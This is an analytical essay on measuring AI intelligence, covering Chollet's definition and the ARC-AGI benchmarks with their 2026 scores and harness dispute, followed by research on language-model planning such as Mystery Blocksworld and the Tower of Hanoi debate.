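Correlations between benchmarks don't show whether an AI model could handle a task nobody trained it for. A more direct method is to give people and machines problems neither has seen. François Chollet designed the best-known test of this kind, ARC-AGI, which now has three versions. During 2026, the best machine score on the third version rose from 0.50% to 100%, though scores also depend heavily on the software around each model.

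### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a single task is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can give a machine as much skill as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the general ability that made this possible would have helped with many other skills. A chess program may have no such ability, since its engineers worked out how it should play. Calling the program intelligent would then credit it with its engineers' ability.

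Chollet uses this argument to answer the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that whenever a computer did something new, such as playing checkers well, critics said it wasn't really thinking. Chollet thinks the critics had a point, because no single skill demonstrates intelligence in a machine, except the skill of acquiring new skills across a broad range of tasks.

He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. He claims only that this definition gives researchers something to measure and aim for, not that it is the one true definition.

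### The formula and three learners

In Chollet's formula, each task contributes this amount to a system's intelligence:

ω × θ × GD ÷ (P + E)

Here θ is the level of skill the system has to reach, and ω is the value the examiner places on reaching it. GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors, and E is experience. If training succeeds only some of the time, the task's contribution shrinks in proportion. The system's intelligence is the average contribution over a scope of tasks.

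The scope consists of tasks that the examiner values and the system can learn. Chollet wants it to cover the tasks that matter to people, because he thinks nobody can yet examine any other range meaningfully. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place every possible agent on one absolute scale. Somebody still has to choose the tasks and assign their values, and he acknowledges that this frame of reference is subjective.

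Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution left unexplained by the system's starting state and the simplest behaviour that succeeds in training. (Chollet writes "explained", but his formula gives the unexplained share.) In one of his examples, a program has to label points on a line as true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, and the simplest rule that fits is "positive numbers are true". The rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. That program is longer, but it's better suited to unfamiliar points.

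Priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a program that is learning chess is barely penalized for also containing an encyclopedia of botany. Experience is the relevant information the system receives in training that is new to it. In another of Chollet's examples, a fast learner absorbs enough in ten steps that further repetition doesn't count against it, while a slow learner needs 100 steps of the same course and all 100 count.

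In an invented example, the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long, and three learners reach the same score. Skill and value are set at 1. Learners A and B each start with 40 of the bits. A sees 10 examples and learns 6 new bits from each. B sees 10,000 examples but learns so little from them that the average example still contains 3 bits it could have used. Those unused bits add up to 30,000, or 300 times the length of the solution. C sees only one example, because its developers built in 90 of the 100 bits.

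| Learner | Examples | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 10,000 | 0.4 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A is about 300 times as efficient as B, not 1,000 times, because the formula counts information rather than examples. If B had learned everything from its first ten examples, the other 9,990 would not have lowered its efficiency, and the two would have tied. The table probably overstates B's efficiency, since 10,000 examples would leave less to generalize than 10 do.

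C looks like the quickest learner of the three, but its developers supplied nine-tenths of the solution, so its generalization difficulty can't exceed 0.1.

Nobody can carry out this calculation for a real system, because the formula measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable. It also requires a full account of what the system knew beforehand. As a practical alternative, Chollet wrote puzzles for which everyone would have roughly the same useful prior knowledge.

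### Solving a grid puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The following puzzle is invented but has the same format.

In the first pair, the first grid shows a green square outline on a black background. The second grid is identical except that the black cells inside the outline have turned yellow. Several rules could explain this. For example, a black cell may turn yellow when there is green somewhere to its left and somewhere to its right. Touching green is not enough, because the cells just outside the outline also touch green and stayed black.

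The second pair contains a closed green outline and a green U, open at the top. Only the closed outline fills with yellow. The cells inside the U stay black, which rules out the idea that a black cell turns yellow whenever it has green on its left and right. The remaining hypothesis is that a black cell turns yellow if every path from it to the edge of the grid crosses green.

The new grid has a crooked green outline in one corner and a large ring with a single cell missing. The solver fills the crooked shape and leaves the ring empty. The rule is "colour in whatever is enclosed", and it doesn't depend on the size, position or shape of the outlines in the examples.

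The solver had to see a group of green cells as one object and to understand inside and outside. Both draw on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about the assumptions people are born with. Chollet lists four kinds of assumptions, which concern objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. Other animals share most of them. He wanted the test to require no other prior knowledge, so it avoids words and even arrows, which people have to learn to read.

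A developer could still get a system to solve this puzzle by writing a routine that fills enclosed areas. The organisers therefore keep some of the puzzles secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they report top scores only on hidden sets, to reduce the risk that a system has seen the questions or that its developers have tuned it to them.

### What the third version adds

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both use grid puzzles, but AI models solve fewer of the puzzles in the second. The ARC Prize foundation, which organises them, announced the second version in March 2025 and the third a year later, according to its blog.

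ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple two-dimensional games played in turns. A grid puzzle provides all the evidence from the start, but in these games a player has to obtain it by trying things, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls exploration. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player also has to model how the game works, figure out what counts as winning, and plan how to win while correcting mistakes. An AI model receives a text version of each frame and the number of the level it is on.

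Legg and Hutter's agents learn their goal from rewards, which arrive after every action. Here the rewards are sparse, so an agent may have to make many moves before it learns whether they were right.

ARC Prize also scores agents on how many actions they take compared with a human baseline, so an agent that finishes every level but wastes many actions gets a low score. The number of actions is a workable substitute for Chollet's measure of experience, because an agent learns something about the game from every action, and one that needs fewer actions has needed less evidence. But it doesn't measure priors, and a model that had practised on a thousand similar games would also need fewer actions.

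A system can solve a problem in few actions and still use a lot of computing. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on its best run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with one harness, while it estimates that a human tester's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since one is a price and the other covers only electricity. Still, Astra may have learned more from each move than people do while using far more energy.

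### Human baselines and machine scores

Two people tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers recruited members of the public without special expertise, and between two and ten people attempted each puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, at least two people solved each puzzle included in the test. People can therefore solve all the puzzles, but a typical person would not necessarily score 100%.

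The same caution applies to ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored only 48%. Both can be true, because ARC Prize's claim is about whether people can finish a game at all, while the 48% also penalizes wasted moves and is an average over all testers.

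Machines' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose slowly at first, taking four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, as Chollet noted when OpenAI's o3 model appeared in December 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). A preview of o3 then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained that system on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles.

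Progress on the third version was much faster. The table gives some of the main results from 2026, all from ARC Prize's own testing. The October and November results come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without naming the harness.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's generic one |
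| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | ARC Prize's generic one |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

Progress before July was uneven. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, both below the March record. Gemini may have used a more helpful harness, so the increase from 62.7% to 97.46% can't be taken as a month's progress.

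Some models do well on the first two versions and almost completely fail the third. The following scores come from the same list.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Inkling 2 Small trails GPT-6.2 by two points on ARC-AGI-1 and by 97 points on ARC-AGI-3. One explanation is that exploring an unfamiliar game requires abilities that solving a grid puzzle doesn't. Another is that a score of 96.5% on the grid puzzles partly reflects practice, because they have been public since 2019 and developers have had years to train models on them. A different harness could also account for some of the gap, but even a threefold improvement would leave Inkling 2 Small below 8% on ARC-AGI-3.

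### The harness dispute

ARC Prize began with a harness (the software around the model) that had no tools or special features, so that no company's model would have an advantage and weaknesses would be easy to see.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that this harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol, which officially scored 7.8%, look much worse than it was. OpenAI's researchers reviewed its games and found that it spent a long time on every move and hardly improved. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to figure out the game again every turn. It could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves.

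OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as many output tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and trains its models to work with them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that harnesses built for the test, or containing knowledge of its format, are still not allowed. He considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder took this as an admission that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

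When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

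| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. Constantin (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She noted that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. She also criticized a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses.

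Constantin is right about that comparison, but her headline goes too far. In OpenAI's own experiment, Sol had retained reasoning and compaction and still scored only 38.3%. That was on the public games, which are deliberately easier than the hidden ones, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games with similar settings. At least 60 points of the difference must therefore come from something other than the memory settings, most likely the model.

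The table also supports OpenAI's diagnosis. On the Standard harness, extra reasoning raises the score a good deal and lowers the cost, because Astra finishes games in fewer moves. With the adapter, reasoning effort makes almost no difference. One would expect this if a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game repeatedly, while a model that keeps it has to do so only once.

Even Astra's lower score, on the Standard harness, beat the average tester's if OpenAI's estimate of 48% for that tester also holds for the hidden games. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

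### Whether memory belongs to the agent

Both harnesses ran the same model, so the dispute is about what counts as part of the agent. Chollet's formalism answers this fairly clearly. His intelligent system consists of a current state, a procedure that produces a solution from that state, and a procedure that updates the state after feedback. What the system remembers between moves is part of its state. A harness that deletes this memory therefore changes the agent rather than isolating it, and 62.7% and 99.9% are the scores of two different agents that share a model.

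The human baseline supports the same conclusion. The people who set it could remember their thinking from one move to the next. If an examiner had erased their memories after every move and left them only a list of moves and a few notes, nobody would have taken their scores as a measure of their capacity.

But not everything an engineer attaches to a model can count as part of the agent, or the engineer could attach the answers. Chollet's rule for harnesses applies his argument that prior knowledge or training can produce skill without general ability. Under this rule, memory that works the same way for a game, a tax return or a long conversation is a general ability, while a note explaining how the games usually work is prior knowledge from someone who has already played them.

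Some harnesses are partly general and partly specific to the test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes one built with a general software product. The agent writes its next plan in one file, while a runner carries out the plan and records the results, including bad moves, in another. Keeping a log would help with almost any long job. However, the runner repeats this loop until the agent has finished every level, so the harness has some knowledge of the test's format built in.

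The Standard harness is still worth keeping because a shared, visible interface makes it easier to compare models from different companies, even if it doesn't bring out their best performance. The reasoning that the adapter preserves is opaque, so outsiders can't easily check what a company's system keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize now intends to publish both kinds of score with clear labels. The Standard score measures what a model can do under common conditions, while the adapter score is closer to what a customer would get.

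### Practice and novelty

The hidden sets stop a model from memorizing the answers, but not from practising the type of question. A person who had solved 5,000 grid puzzles would find the next one easier, even if she had never seen it.

Gignac and Szodorai set a much stricter standard. They require the task to be new to the test-taker, who ideally shouldn't know what type of question to expect. Otherwise the result measures achievement or expertise. By that standard, o3's 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 was not a clean measure of intelligence, because OpenAI had trained it on puzzles of the same type. Few people who had taken a similar test before would meet the standard either.

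Under Chollet's formula, a system that has practised gets less credit for a high score, but still gets some. Training on similar puzzles gives the system more priors and leaves less to generalize, which moves it towards learner C. But ARC-AGI scores don't include this correction, so a score of 100% could come from a system like A, B or C, and only the company that trained it might be able to tell which.

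It is unclear what to count as priors. Chollet wants to correct for knowledge about the world but not for knowledge about how to learn, which he regards as intelligence itself. He admits that the boundary is subjective, because knowing some things makes it easier to learn others. A language model picks up both kinds of knowledge from the same text. Two examiners could therefore reach very different estimates of its intelligence from the same score, if one treated all of that training as knowledge to subtract and the other treated much of it as the formation of an intelligent system.

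A new version of ARC-AGI is a rough test of how much practice matters. Claude Opus 4.8 scored up to 92.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only about 1.5% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's post on the model. OpenAI's experiment suggests that some of the drop could be due to the harness. Even so, the high scores on grids were a poor guide to how the model would do when the form of the problem changed. This is a weakness in the first two versions as measures of intelligence, and the top scores on the third could have the same weakness when a fourth appears.

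### Learning as one skill among several

Gignac and Szodorai also object that a definition based on acquiring skills is too narrow, because learning is only one of the many abilities that make up human intelligence. Someone locked out of her home may get in through a neighbour's balcony without learning anything she will use again.

Chollet's definition can cover more of these cases than the objection suggests, because he uses "skill" very broadly. In his terms, a system that looks at three pairs of grids and produces a rule for the fourth has acquired a skill, though most people would call this reasoning. Similarly, the locked-out tenant has produced a program for getting into one flat. His definition fits less naturally when there is nothing left to learn. For example, two players may know the rules of a game equally well and differ only in how far ahead they can plan. The longer definition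 of intelligence lists planning separately from learning, so the better player's planning can count directly toward intelligence.

The definition of intelligence as the capacity to reach goals also treats efficiency differently from Chollet's definition. Suppose two joiners make equally good chairs, but one needed a year's apprenticeship and the other five. Chollet would rank the first higher, other things being equal. If intelligence is the capacity to reach goals, and the only goal is to make chairs, they are equal. If a customer then orders a spiral staircase, which neither has built, the quick learner probably has the advantage. Efficient learning matters to the capacity to reach goals because no apprenticeship covers everything. The more unfamiliar circumstances an examiner includes, the more closely the two definitions' rankings will agree.

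ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. This is a reason to take the recent scores seriously. Chollet's argument against the chess program doesn't apply well here, because the engineers hadn't seen the hidden games and couldn't have worked out their rules in advance. They may have trained the model on similar games, but the system still had to discover how each new one worked.

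ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have a narrow format and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize is considering how a later test could measure open-ended innovation.

Early reactions to the first model with a perfect score also suggest that the games leave a good deal untested. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), relying on another news site, reports that users complained of odd questions in the middle of long tasks, answers that were hard to interpret and steps repeated in loops. The model scored 53 on an index of coding ability, the same as its predecessor. Zvi, in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter on AI, concluded that it had the intelligence but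 had become less useful in many ways. These impressions formed within days of the release, and an OpenAI employee attributed part of the gap between early reviews and public reactions to late changes in the model. But an agent with a perfect score for economy of actions shouldn't repeat the same steps in a loop, so Astra's skill in the games doesn't reliably carry over to ordinary work.

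## Experiments on planning and symbol manipulation

A player who loses an ARC-AGI-3 game may have failed to explore, learn the rules or plan. Puzzles that give all the rules at the start test planning more or less on its own. Language models did badly on such puzzles in 2023, especially when experimenters replaced familiar words with unrelated ones. By 2026, the best model in one comparison solved slightly more of these puzzles than programs built for planning. Models have also made mistakes partway through long solutions, and researchers disagree about whether that is a failure of reasoning.

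### Planning as search

A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before an agent can take it, and effects that change the state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, a hand rearranges blocks on a table. It holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top. Suppose block C sits on A, and B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

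The shortest plan is to move C from A to the table, then put B on C, then A on B. The first move achieves neither part of the goal, so a solver has to look ahead to see why it helps. Working on one part of the goal at a time takes extra moves. A solver who starts by putting B on C buries A under both blocks. One who starts with A moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to lift B.

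The starting position allows three moves: C to the table, C onto B, or B onto C. There are 10 sequences of two moves and 31 of three, and only one of those 31 builds the tower. There are 106,165 sequences of ten moves. In general, if every state offers k moves, there are k^D sequences of length D. A program can save work by noticing when two sequences lead to the same arrangement, since three blocks have only 13 arrangements. But five blocks have 501, and ten have nearly 59 million.

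Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), described the task of intelligence as preventing the exponential explosion of search. Chess programs of the time sometimes searched a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence. They also doubted that a computer could play good chess by brute force. Deep Blue later did so largely by searching, which contradicts their forecast but not their conclusion about measuring intelligence.

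Sometimes a better description of a problem removes the need to search. For example, suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take too long. But each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners have the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

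### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon also proposed that a system needs to be a physical symbol system to solve such problems. A physical symbol system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, expressions built from those symbols, and processes that create, copy, change and destroy expressions. In a Blocksworld program, "B on C" could be an expression, which the program would delete when it lifted B.

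An expression in a symbol system designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression that designates a process the system can carry out, as a line of a computer program does. General-purpose computers fit this description closely.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. They measured intelligence by how well a system achieves stated ends despite variations and difficulties in its surroundings, and they regarded it as a matter of degree.

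Newell and Simon presented the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, they pointed to programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work and played chess at the level of a competent amateur. As evidence that they are necessary, Newell and Simon cited psychologists who recorded people thinking aloud and wrote programs that reproduced their steps. They also counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory as evidence.

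That last argument weakened in the 1980s, when connectionists developed networks of simple units that store what they learn in the strengths of their connections. No single part of such a network has to stand for "block" or "on", so a network might be intelligent without containing symbols in Newell and Simon's sense. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1988 that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This ability would be expected if thoughts have parts that can change places, and they argued that a network would have it only if it served as hardware for a symbol system.

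Language models are neural networks, so their success at planning could count against the claim that intelligence requires a symbol system. It could also mean that training has produced something like a symbol system inside the network. The physical symbol system hypothesis becomes trivial if any pattern of signals counts as a symbol, because it then amounts only to the claim that a digital machine can be intelligent. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in the online article *Physical symbol system*, remark that sufficiency is then "a given" for anyone who isn't a dualist or a mystic.

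Supporters of embodied cognition object that intelligence depends on a body's contact with the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that a robot doesn't need a symbolic model of its surroundings, because it can keep sensing them. Blocksworld gives the solver a complete and correct list of facts, whereas a real robot has to find out whether a block is clear, and may drop the block. Newell and Simon acknowledged that programs were still far below human level in recognising scenes, understanding speech and moving about.

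The definition of intelligence requires much less than the hypothesis, because it treats symbol manipulation as one of several means of reaching goals. A crow that opens a latch can count as showing intelligence whether or not its brain contains symbolic expressions.

### Renaming the blocks

An agent that plans by manipulating symbols should do equally well if all the names in a problem change and the rules stay the same, because symbol manipulation depends only on form. Drew McDermott introduced renamed problems to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked on any kind of puzzle.

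Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues applied the same test to language models in *PlanBench* (2022). Their Mystery Blocksworld replaces the usual words with misleading ones. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) lists the vocabulary, which turns the three-block plan into this:

| Ordinary action | Renamed action |
|---|---|
| Unstack C, A | Feast C, A |
| Put down C | Succumb C |
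| Pick up B | Attack B |
| Stack B, C | Overcome B, C |
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Stack A, B | Overcome A, B |

"On top of" becomes "craves", so the goal is now that A craves B and B craves C. "Holding" becomes "pain", and "clear" becomes "province". An agent can perform the action "overcome X, Y" only if "pain X" and "province Y" are both true, and afterwards X craves Y. The instructions sound nonsensical, but a solver can follow them without knowing they are about blocks.

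GPT-4 solved only 26 of 600 problems with this vocabulary and 12 of 600 when the names were random strings, both far below its score on ordinary Blocksworld. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), by the same group, concluded that the models' occasional successes probably came from matching patterns, because changing the names should not affect reasoning. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* reports that a model trained on ordinary Blocksworld kept reverting to the old actions when it was supposed to use the new ones.

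In 2024, OpenAI's o1 models did much better. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports 247 correct plans out of 600 in Mystery Blocksworld and 224 out of 600 with random names. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 in both versions in about a quarter of a second per problem, while o1 averaged 82 and 111 seconds respectively. The paper also proposes giving the model the dictionary as a test. A model that can combine reasoning steps should then close most of the gap, because it could translate the problem into ordinary Blocksworld, solve it and translate the answer back.

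If a model scores lower after the terms in a puzzle are renamed, it was getting some help from the meanings of the words, but it may still have other ways to plan. A good score after renaming isn't conclusive either, since the model may recognise a familiar puzzle under its new names.

### Language models against planning programs

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems than PlanBench's. Their Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and some plans exceed 1,000 steps, whereas PlanBench's have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including block stacking, lift control and deliveries. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Three conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. In the renamed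 version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the names.

| Solver | Ordinary tasks solved (of 360) | Renamed tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

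After renaming, DeepSeek-R1 solved about two-fifths fewer tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. The models that planned better thus relied less on the original names, as one would expect if they were getting better at manipulating symbols. Gemini led narrowly on ordinary tasks overall, but the gap varied widely between domains. It beat Scorpion Maidu in four of the eight domains and lost in the other four, including planning for planetary rovers, where it solved 16 tasks to Maidu's 31.

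Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the renamed domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. Memory of similar puzzles may have helped it there. But it never recognised the other four, and renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved in those only from 141 to 134. In the four it did recognise, the number fell from 104 to 97. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success on the renamed tasks.

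These tasks accept any valid plan, which makes some of them easier than their length suggests. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This method always works and needs no search, even with 477 blocks, though it may waste moves. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage there. Conventional planners also typically needed only seconds on one processor core, while the language models required large clusters of specialised chips.

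### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple had reached a far more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models on four puzzles that an experimenter can lengthen without changing the rules, including Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

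In the third puzzle, checkers of two colours swap ends of a line by sliding and jumping. In the fourth, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they were well below their length limit. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit.

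Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he says was mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. He argued that models cut their answers short because a full list of moves was too long, and some outputs gave this as the reason for stopping. But he estimated that a typical output limit left room for 12 or 13 disks, and he conceded that the collapse came well before that. Shortening answers also would not explain the finding by Shojaee and colleagues that with eight disks, which require 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40.

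Lawsen was right that the river crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reliably solved the river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, because few sequences of crossings are safe in that case. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find. For the Tower of Hanoi, they removed the problem of long answers by asking for a few moves at a time, but the model still struggled with about eight disks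 or more.

### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

The Tower of Hanoi has a short general solution. To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^n − 1 in total. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, and twenty take 1,048,575. The same procedure works for any number of disks, so a solver who knows it must make more moves for a taller tower but doesn't have to discover anything new.

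Lawsen asked several models to write a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They succeeded nearly every time, though he ran few trials. The models could evidently produce the procedure, but this is weak evidence that they could have worked it out themselves, because it appears in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues instead put the procedure in the instructions, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Both results suggest that the difficulty was in carrying out the procedure.

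Rare errors on single moves can sharply reduce a solver's chance of completing the whole puzzle. The following table is for a hypothetical solver that knows the procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, however many disks there are.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report abrupt falls in accuracy across nine kinds of puzzle. They had predicted that accuracy would decline gradually if the models were genuinely reasoning, so they took the sudden falls as evidence of brittle shortcuts. But their own formula for compounding errors, which is also the one used for the table, produces a steep fall without any shortcuts. Their finding that improvement on one kind of puzzle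 didn't carry over to others is better evidence for their view.

A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results either, because mistakes seem to become more likely when there are more disks to keep track of. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. A 95% success rate over 31 moves would imply about 600 correct moves, on average, before the first mistake. But with ten disks, models typically went wrong within about 100 moves, and with twelve, Claude failed before move 50.

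Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured execution separately by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. They found that a model makes more mistakes when the text it is working from contains its own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it. They also stress that small improvements in accuracy matter a lot, since a solver that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one at 99.9% has an even chance of completing about 690.

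A model can make a mistake in execution either by choosing a bad move or by choosing a correct move but then misrecording where the disks are. *LEAD* (2026) distinguishes the two by having models give both the next move and the resulting position.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The system gives each step to several separate calls to a language model and chooses among their answers by vote. If each call is wrong once in a thousand times, and the mistakes are independent, a majority of five is wrong about once in 100 million steps. The system can therefore be far more reliable than the model. But engineers decided how to divide up the task, so the system's success is not evidence that the model could have organised the work itself.

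Lawsen describes writing out the moves as "typing" rather than reasoning, which seems too generous to the models. Keeping track of disks by fixed rules is symbol manipulation, which the definition of intelligence includes alongside planning, and a model that loses track has failed at it. Shojaee and colleagues also refused to let models run programs, comparing a model that does so to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The ban makes sense for testing the model's own reasoning, but writing a program is an excellent plan if the goal is simply to move the disks.

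### People on the same puzzles

People also make mistakes on these puzzles. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier paper with the same title as the PlanBench group's later one, reports a preliminary success rate of 70% for people asked to find the shortest plan for Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. Some of those who failed may have found a plan that was too long. A planning program solves these problems almost instantly.

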